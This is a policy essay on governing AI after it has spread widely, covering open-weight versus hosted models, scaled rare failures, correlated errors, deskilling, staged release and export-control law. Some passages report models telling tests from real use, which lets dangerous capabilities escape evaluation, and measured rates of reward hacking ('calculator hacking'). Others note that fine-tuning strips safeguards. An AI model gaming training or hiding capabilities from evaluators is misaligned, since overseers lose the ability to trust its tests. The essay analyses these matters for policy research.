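# Governing AI after it has spread: how wide deployment changes risk and what governments can still do

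## The late stage of the AI lifecycle

Governments can regulate an AI model before its release, through rules on how developers train and test it, or after its release, when people are already using it. Their options after release depend a good deal on where the model runs. Hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run on their provider's servers, and users reach them through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and modify it.

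The provider of a hosted model can retrain it, add a filter, close an account or shut the model down, and a fix reaches every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of this control on release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, calls such releases irreversible. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the files down, which deters many casual misusers but does not stop someone who has saved a copy or can find one elsewhere. Anyone who has the weights can also train away the model's refusals without the developer seeing it.

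The same openness also has benefits. A small team can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language that no large company serves, and an organisation can process sensitive records on its own computers. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed.

What a government can do about a deployed model depends on what the provider can still do. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Italy's privacy regulator opened an investigation into ChatGPT in March 2023 over OpenAI's use of personal data. Service in Italy stopped, then resumed within four weeks, after OpenAI changed how it presented its privacy policy to users. The regulator could deal with a single company that controlled the service, but no single company controls model weights once they have been downloaded. A government can still act against the platforms that host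 the files, the firms that build products on the model and the people who use it to break the law, but it has no practical way to recover the copies on private machines. Bengio and colleagues also note that it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when a third party has modified the model.

Thieves could copy the weights of a hosted model, which would then pose the risks of an open-weight one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Switching off a hosted model also doesn't remove its capability from use if users can move to a competitor that offers the same one. "Diffusion" here therefore means the spread of a capability to more users, developers and uses by any route, and the "late stage" is the period when a model or capability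 is in wide use and hard to take back. Open-weight models become hard to take back through copying, while hosted models can become so more slowly, as people and institutions come to depend on them.

### Three stages and their policy levers

The idea that late risks need their own policies dates back to at least August 2023, when Janjeva and colleagues wrote a paper to guide UK policymakers. They wrote it for two British research bodies, the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The paper divides the life of an AI system into three stages.

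During design, training and testing, the risks include privacy violations, stolen models and dangerous capabilities that a developer fails to catch. During deployment and usage, they include accidents, careless deployment and malicious use. In longer-term deployment and diffusion, AI has become part of the economy and public life. It can then do harm by changing incentives, how much people depend on it and who holds power, even if no particular system fails and no one misuses it. Problems from one stage can also cause harm in a later one. If a developer leaves a model able to deceive people, malicious users can exploit that ability after it is deployed.

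Their main rule is to intervene where a risk first arises, because a measure aimed at the source can be narrower and interfere less with useful innovation. They group policy levers under three goals: giving policymakers visibility, promoting best practice, and setting incentives and enforcing rules. The levers for the two stages after release are listed below.

| Goal | Deployment and usage | Longer-term deployment and diffusion |
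|---|---|---|
| Visibility and understanding | Incident sharing; bounties for outsiders who find flaws | Measuring job displacement; evaluating AI innovation worldwide; tracking public attitudes |
| Best practice | Pre-deployment checklists and post-deployment monitoring; public demonstrations and deliberation before deployment | Watermarking and authorship detection; antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation; public-sector skills |
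| Incentives and enforcement | "Red lines" for certain uses; export controls; legal liability | Investment screening; public computing resources; redistributive economic policies |

The visibility levers in the right-hand column mostly involve measurement. Janjeva and colleagues want governments to track in real time which parts of the labour market are close to a tipping point for automation, including declines in job quality as well as job losses. They also propose tracking the global pace of AI research through publication data and open-source intelligence. To understand public attitudes, they want governments to go beyond national polling and pay particular attention to people AI has already harmed, such as platform workers whose conditions have worsened because of algorithmic decisions and school students who suffered from discriminatory algorithmic marking.

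Watermarking means embedding a hidden signal in AI-generated text, images or sound so that others can recognise where it came from. The paper treats this as a global task to which Britain could contribute small pilot projects. The antitrust proposal is a legal exemption that could let competing developers work together on flaws, since they may otherwise avoid sharing safety knowledge for fear of breaking competition law. Training for officials would cover using AI tools and recognising their risks.

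The incentives are the most varied group. Investment screening lets a government review and block foreign purchases of sensitive companies. By 2023, Britain had used this power to stop Chinese-owned firms from acquiring British companies in robotic vision, chip-design software and chip manufacturing. Public computing resources would make it cheaper for people outside the largest companies to train and test models, and so reduce the concentration of powerful AI. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that if advanced AI displaces workers widely rather than making them more productive, governments should consider redistribution through "windfall clauses", under which the companies with the largest share of the AI market would give up part of any exceptional profits.

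None of these nine levers withdraws or restricts a model that is already out. Watermarking comes closest to affecting one, but it works best where a provider controls the output, and users can tamper with or remove the marks. Investment screening affects who will own the next generation of companies. Public computing resources could even speed up diffusion, which is presumably why the paper proposes tiered access and reviews of the models. The tools with more legal force, such as liability and export controls, are listed under the earlier stage. The late-stage proposals are largely about managing the society around the technology. The paper was written when ChatGPT was nine months old, and it sets out options without testing whether any of them work.

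### Why incident sharing and monitoring carry over

The table lists incident sharing and post-deployment monitoring under deployment and usage, although both seem suited to the late stage. This placement fits the rule of acting near the source, since accidents and misuse begin when people start using a system. But both measures are still needed long after that.

Janjeva and colleagues say that systematic collection of incidents could reveal patterns with long-term policy implications. A single wrong answer from a commercial chatbot usually matters little, but they observe that the cumulative harm of many such mistakes is hard to quantify. Detecting that harm requires years of records. Testing before release cannot replace those records, because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected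 until deployment.

Governments that want to prepare hospitals, banks or schools for AI-related harm need to know which harms are occurring and whether the preparations help. Bengio and colleagues list post-deployment monitoring and incident reports among the evidence that would let policymakers try out, assess and revise protective measures. When a model is hosted, its provider can also use this evidence to fix the model directly. For an open-weight model, the evidence mostly helps everyone else protect themselves, and it is harder to collect because no provider sees the usage. A developer may also be training a new model while its predecessor is in wide use, so evidence from the late stage of the old model can arrive early in the new one's development.

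### The Collingridge dilemma

If control weakens after release, governments have reason to act sooner, but they then face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

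*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies have handled such problems, explains both halves of the dilemma. A technology's effects are hard to know early because many of them do not exist yet. They appear after companies have turned an invention into products and sold them at scale, and people have changed their habits around them. The technology is hard to control later because those companies and people now have a stake in keeping things as they are, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

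By this measure AI is well on its way to the late stage. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives the late February figure as 900 million and also reports that the company has more than two million business customers. Use is very uneven. In February, Bengio and colleagues estimated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

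The knowledge half also applies to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" and add that a hasty rule can become entrenched too, even if it does not work.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the case for strong intervention may weaken with time, contrary to the usual instinct to wait for better evidence and then intervene firmly. It compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders does most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The comparison is persuasive for a capability that one bad actor could use to cause a disaster, since a late restriction would miss the copies already in circulation. It is less persuasive for something like a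 biased system that scores benefit claims, because the agency running it can still correct it years later, although the delay will have harmed the people whose claims it scored unfairly.

Regulation can still succeed despite the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to four decades in which industrial democracies greatly reduced pollution and made flying very safe. Millions of cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up, but control did catch up. The article ties these successes to particular conditions. Regulators already understood how exhaust gases travel and do damage, even when the engines were new. In aviation and nuclear power, a limited number of competent organisations ran the systems, so engineers could build in layers of precaution without knowing every way an accident might start. Catching up also depended on nature being able to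 tolerate the delay.

AI meets these conditions only in part. The article lists it among the weakly defined technologies, where one name covers many different activities and rules are liable to apply to the wrong ones. A hosted model resembles a power station in that a known company runs it from known facilities. An open-weight model on thousands of private computers is closer to firearms, another of the article's examples, because any control has to reach many scattered users.

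Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out against more fatalistic readings. Genus and Stirling explain that he wanted societies to favour decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are cheap to correct. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and preferred many small units to a few very large ones, because variety keeps other options open. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology had become entrenched.

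For AI, parts of this advice conflict. A company that hosts its model can easily reverse a mistaken release, but hosting can leave a whole economy dependent on a few companies and their large data centres. Open weights spread the technology across many independent operators, which is the variety Collingridge favoured, but nobody can undo their release.

Views on what governments should do fall roughly into three camps. The first would keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading, so that society keeps the control it still has. The second expects many capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would use the time before they become common to adapt society to them. The third favours open diffusion and would deal with the harms through ordinary law.

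## How wide deployment changes the risks

The risk from an AI model can grow even if the model stays the same. A flaw that hardly matters with a thousand users may matter a great deal with a billion, or when every hospital in a region relies on the same software. Five mechanisms can produce this effect, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Rare failures add up

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in a million users each week. A developer running a trial with 10,000 users would expect to wait about two years for the first case. Among the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week, the same rate would mean about 1,200 cases a week, or more than 60,000 a year. The risk to each user is the same in both cases, and a single user might reasonably ignore it, but a health ministry could not ignore the total number of people harmed.

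OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If those shares still held among 1.2 billion users, they would amount to about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. They are also uncertain, because when something is this rare, even an accurate test can produce more false positives than true ones. But they give a sense of how often a bad answer could have serious consequences.

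Developers are trying to estimate such rates before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next response, and used an automated grader to count misbehaviour. They then compared the predicted rates with the real rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but they predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2. Calculator hacking is a type of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole in how training scores a model. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

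Even a perfect simulation would miss the rarest failures. If something goes wrong once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million has only about a 10% chance of including even one case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad output, then extrapolating how the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries. Its forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. The method requires the developer to know which bad output to look for.

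### More people can misuse the same capability

A model can also cause harm by doing exactly what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people made without their consent, although nobody has systematic data on how common these uses are.

Wide deployment can increase misuse without making anyone more malicious. Suppose one person in 100,000 would commit a certain crime if they knew how. If only 10,000 specialists know how, the expected number of offenders is 0.1. If a model gives the same ability to 100 million people, the expected number rises to 1,000. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since would-be offenders may also need money, materials or confidence that they won't get caught.

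It is unclear how much AI models help people commit the most serious crimes. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. These results are a reason for caution, but they do not show that a novice could succeed.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Position* that people can also add to a model's abilities after its release. One way is to build a scaffold, software that connects a model to tools and guides it through a long task. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but a scaffold can be cheap, and anyone can copy its design once it is public. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in late 2025. This case illustrates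 the technique but is weaker evidence of its spread to novices, because a state-backed group already has expertise.

In their other example, which is closer to ordinary use, researchers got a small open-weight model from the Qwen family to perform on par with larger models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by spending more computing power on each answer. A developer may therefore judge a small model harmless and later find that users are getting much better performance from it.

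### Many organisations share one model's flaws

Suppose ten hospitals each use an AI tool to check the same patient's scan, and each tool has a 1% chance of missing the tumour. If the tools fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 10^-20, which is effectively zero. If all ten hospitals use the same tool, the chance is 1%. The expected number of misses is 0.1 in both cases, but with a shared tool the misses happen together, so a second opinion from another hospital is worthless.

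Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, an idea Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). When researchers compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. The researchers studied a single health system, so the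 miss rate may have been different elsewhere.

Buying from different companies may not solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42% against about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, and those are the models organisations most want to buy.

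The team also simulated a job market in which 20 firms used language models to rank applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been poor candidates.

Monoculture had a benefit in a further simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because the favoured candidates could choose from several offers.

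*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is less striking than it looks, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster in the same direction, and the pattern of answers suggests that the models had seen some outcomes in their training data.

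A similar doubt applies to the multiple-choice results, because even unrelated models will tend to fail on the harder questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the leaderboard models' answers, adjusting for question difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment complicates this result. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, questions in that blind spot will just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when they analysed them alone, but correlated once they added other companies' models. They cannot yet tell which explanation is right.

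When all ten tools miss the same tumour, the reason matters for policy. If the tools share a flaw because they were trained in similar ways, a health ministry could reduce the danger by having hospitals buy tools that were trained differently, but more variety would achieve little if the scan is simply hard to read. Benchmarks and simulations cannot show how often real organisations fail together.

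### Interacting agents can set off cascades

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as placing orders or changing files, with little supervision. When many organisations use agents, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread from one to the next. Goemans and colleagues call this a cascading failure and give financial markets as an example of where it could happen.

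Much simpler software has already done something similar. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another's orders.

Such events are hard to foresee because a modest rise in how often one mistake triggers others can greatly increase the total. Suppose each mistaken action by an agent triggers, on average, 0.5 further mistaken actions by others. One initial mistake then leads to two in total, including the original. If the average is 0.9, it leads to ten. If the average is above 1, the chain can keep growing until someone intervenes or it runs out of agents to affect. The average depends on how closely people have connected the agents and how quickly the agents act, so the total can rise fivefold even if each agent is as reliable as before. Monoculture could make this worse, since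 agents built on the same model are more likely to react to a shock in the same way.

The evidence for this mechanism is the weakest of the five. Goemans and colleagues define the risk but don't measure it, and the flash crash is little help in estimating how often agents based on language models would set off a cascade or how far it would spread.

### People and institutions come to depend on AI

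Janjeva and colleagues use "structural" for the late-stage harms that need no failure or misuse. They single out five kinds:

- economic harm, including lost jobs;
- discrimination and inequality;
- damage to people's ability to form reliable beliefs and think freely;
- instability between countries;
- concentration of wealth and power.

The last kind can reinforce itself, because a company or country that dominates AI gains money and influence it can use to stay ahead. Janjeva and colleagues also warn that people who routinely leave decisions to AI may lose the judgement they would need in an emergency.

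The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The centres then used the tool for some procedures and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

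The study cannot show that AI caused the drop. The patients in the second period included more men and had a slightly lower median age, and adjusting for known differences may not have made the two groups comparable. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the team did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure hardly changed.

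A later Norwegian trial found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of procedures before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Both this result and the Polish one could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so any loss may have faded. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a small effect among its seven less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

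Training with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those trained with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally.

Dependence can also weaken people's judgement while the tool is running. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that human reviewers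 will reliably catch an AI's mistakes.

### Why testing one model is not enough

A developer testing the hospital tool would measure the same 99% success rate whether one hospital later bought it or all ten did. But the chance that every hospital misses the same tumour depends on how many of them buy the tool after the test. Similarly, the length of a cascade depends on which other agents are connected, and the amount of misuse depends on who gets access and what they build. A doctor's loss of skill shows up when the doctor has to work without the tool, perhaps months later.

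Larger tests mainly help with rare failures, and even there they leave gaps. Williams and colleagues excluded from their main analysis any traffic from business customers, from outside software that connects to OpenAI's models and from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Agents are probably most likely to interact in these settings.

Goemans and colleagues conclude that governments should keep testing models but also oversee the companies, agents and larger systems involved. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if regulators looked beyond model developers, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

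### How diffusion can lower risks

Benefits grow with the number of users too. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI cut their reading workload by 44%. At that rate, AI would help find about 1,400 more cancers per million women screened, although the trial did not measure whether fewer women died. A health service might reasonably accept some loss of radiologists' skill at working without AI for such a gain, provided the tool is almost always available.

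Both attackers and defenders gain tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent based on such a model to find a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Goemans and colleagues note that many outside teams have since built systems that help find flaws automatically. Whether these tools make software safer overall depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly someone fixes it.

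A large user base also reveals rare problems, which the provider of a hosted model can correct for everyone. OpenAI estimates that a 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80% in sensitive mental-health conversations.

Finally, when several companies offer similar capabilities, users depend less on any one of them. A hospital with two suppliers of tumour-detection tools can keep working when one has an outage, even if both tools tend to miss the same tumours.

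## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading

Some AI capabilities may leave no time for corrections such as replacing a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool or retraining a hosted chatbot. This applies above all to the ability to help someone start a pandemic or shut down a power grid. The first camp wants to keep such capabilities from becoming widely available, so it favours capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI models can do or who can get them.

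The argument starts with the fact that open-weight releases cannot be undone, which makes misjudgements more serious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as a defining feature of the risk from such releases. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (CNAS, 2026) warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, a developer may clear a model by mistake, and if the model is open, it will then spread worldwide.

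The risk of catastrophe also depends on the worst user, whereas everyday harm depends more on typical users. If a million people can use a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it, the chance that at least one of them will in a given year is 63%. With 1,000 users, it is 0.1%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Vetting users doesn't remove the danger. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

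Finally, delay lets a developer still decide not to release a model. Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights now or test it for another year, and the delay would cost society $10 billion in lost benefits. If the model might cause $1 trillion of damage and the tests would reveal that danger, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above 1%. If the tests would catch only half of dangerous models, the chance has to be above 2%. If a rival is about to publish an equivalent model, waiting achieves very little.

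### From risk checks to a halt

Some people hold this view much more strongly than others. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but would not exempt their developers from duties to reduce risk. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject a simple choice between open and closed. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) advised the US government to consider narrow export controls on open models with worrying biological capabilities, such as making it much easier to create viruses that could start a pandemic.

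In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a nonproliferation policy modelled on efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, developers would guard their model weights against theft, and models would have safeguards against misuse. The United States would still compete to build more capable AI.

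In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to that competition because they think nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than humans, and that a first failure would leave no survivors to learn from it. If they are right, controls on diffusion would come too late, because the model would be dangerous as soon as it existed, even if it never left the laboratory. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. A halt would give up large benefits and need the agreement of every country able to build such a system, so the case for it depends heavily on how likely the first failure is to be fatal.

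### Staged access and the threshold for release

A developer can expand access to a tool gradually instead of withholding it entirely. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on risk. A tool that predicts how readily a new virus will spread can guide vaccine development, but it could also help someone design a more harmful variant. Under managed access, researchers could still use the tool, and its provider could see how they used it.

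Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models, used staged access for GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered it through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged access reduces risk only if the developer is willing to halt the release when tests go badly.

Someone also has to decide which models to hold back. Z.AI and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced Tse and colleagues' framework together, and it bases the decision on four factors:

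- **Deployment environment** covers where people will run the model and under what oversight.
- **Threat source** covers who or what could cause harm, including hostile users, human error and flaws in the model itself.
- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do once its safeguards are gone.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when its risk exceeds what society can absorb. A model might therefore be acceptable only where DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

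An open-weight model crosses the threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because nobody can monitor its users or close their accounts. Developers are supposed to judge it by what a well-resourced team could make it do after retraining. Less skilled users matter too, because one professional team can remove its safeguards and publish the result for everyone else.

Safeguards can be easy to strip. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data has held up better, because retraining cannot simply reactivate something the model never learned. But users may still be able to supply the missing information, for example through a search tool.

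The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. The framework has no formula for combining the four factors and relies on "holistic judgment", so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. Developers also have a commercial interest in the result.

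Resilience is especially hard to apply to open weights, because they reach every country at once. A pandemic could start anywhere, so good DNA screening in one country offers limited protection if a malicious user can order DNA from another.

The framework also recommends comparing each release with what is already available and applying the heaviest checks to open models that surpass the best closed ones. This comparison is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series, because ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% raise it by 63% in total. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

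### Licensing and free speech

A government can make such checks compulsory by requiring developers to get a licence before they release a model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system in the United States, run under a framework that the Trump administration had not published by mid-October.

The main legal objection is that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. It draws on 1990s cases in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software, and federal judges agreed that source code could be speech.

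Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that model weights differ from source code. People write and read source code, whereas a training process produces weights, which even experts struggle to interpret. A law that restricts dangerous weights targets what they do, not any message they express. On this view, courts should at most apply intermediate scrutiny, which allows a restriction that serves a substantial public interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. Preventing mass casualties would easily count as such an interest.

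Another Lawfare essay argues the opposite, that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they make them from. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, a much harder test that some regulation could still pass.

The functional argument seems stronger for a model that designs viruses than for one that mainly writes prose. Still, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. US law already offers a model in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to prove their case before a judge. An unpublished licensing framework would be hard to defend by that standard, because developers could not tell what it required.

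### What counts as an export

Export controls already let the US government require licenses. A company exports an item when it sends or takes it abroad. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a company also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Giving a foreign engineer the model weights themselves probably counts as a release.

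Answering a foreigner's prompt differs from exporting a model's weights, because the user never sees the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to cloud software was not an export. The Commerce Department departed from that position in June 2026, when it required Anthropic to get a licence before foreigners could use two of its models.

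The department could argue that giving a rival access to a model can amount to transferring it, since the rival can train its own model on enough of the answers, a technique known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Export controls have usually not applied to published material. The regulations exempt software already widely available, partly to protect free access to information. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, but it left out open-weight models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open AI development uncontrolled.

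The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Each advance in open models could therefore have exempted more closed ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is a plausible one. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that much hardware, but they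 could try to rent it, so a government might require cloud companies to check their customers. Such checks would not restrict smaller models that run on a laptop.

### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control catalogue, 23 of them related to AI. The proposed additions include AI-driven generation of malicious code, AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, core language-model technologies and AI chip design, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

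According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, and restricted ones, whose export requires a review. Of the 40 additions, 14 are prohibited and 26 are restricted.

The draft distinguishes between transferring a model and offering access to it:

| How a Chinese AI model or technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
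|---|---|
| Website, app, programming interface or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Easier licensing possible |
| Local installation abroad | Restrictions possible if it transfers controlled technology |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Outside the controls |

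Under this draft, a foreign company could keep sending prompts to a powerful Chinese model but might not be able to install it on its own servers. This is close to the traditional US position and almost the reverse of the June order to Anthropic. The draft would protect Chinese technology from copying but do little to stop a foreign criminal from misusing a hosted model. Preventing that misuse would depend on the provider's own safeguards.

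The effect on open weights is less clear. The exemption covers technology that is already public, but new weights are private until the developer posts them. The commerce ministry says open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences, which suggests that at least some would need one. Getting an automatic licence may require little more than filling in a form, but the requirement would let officials tighten the rules later.

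In a July speech, Chinese President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. CNAS reports that in July officials had discussed limits on overseas access with leading companies, including options as strict as barring public release.

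The public consultation ran until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that exporters had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the proposal, while the final rules were pending.

### If other countries release anyway

The main practical objection is that one country's restraint achieves little if developers elsewhere publish the same capability. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 65%. If a government stopped five of them, the chance would fall to 41%. That is a substantial reduction, but far from containment, and the cumulative chance of a release grows every year.

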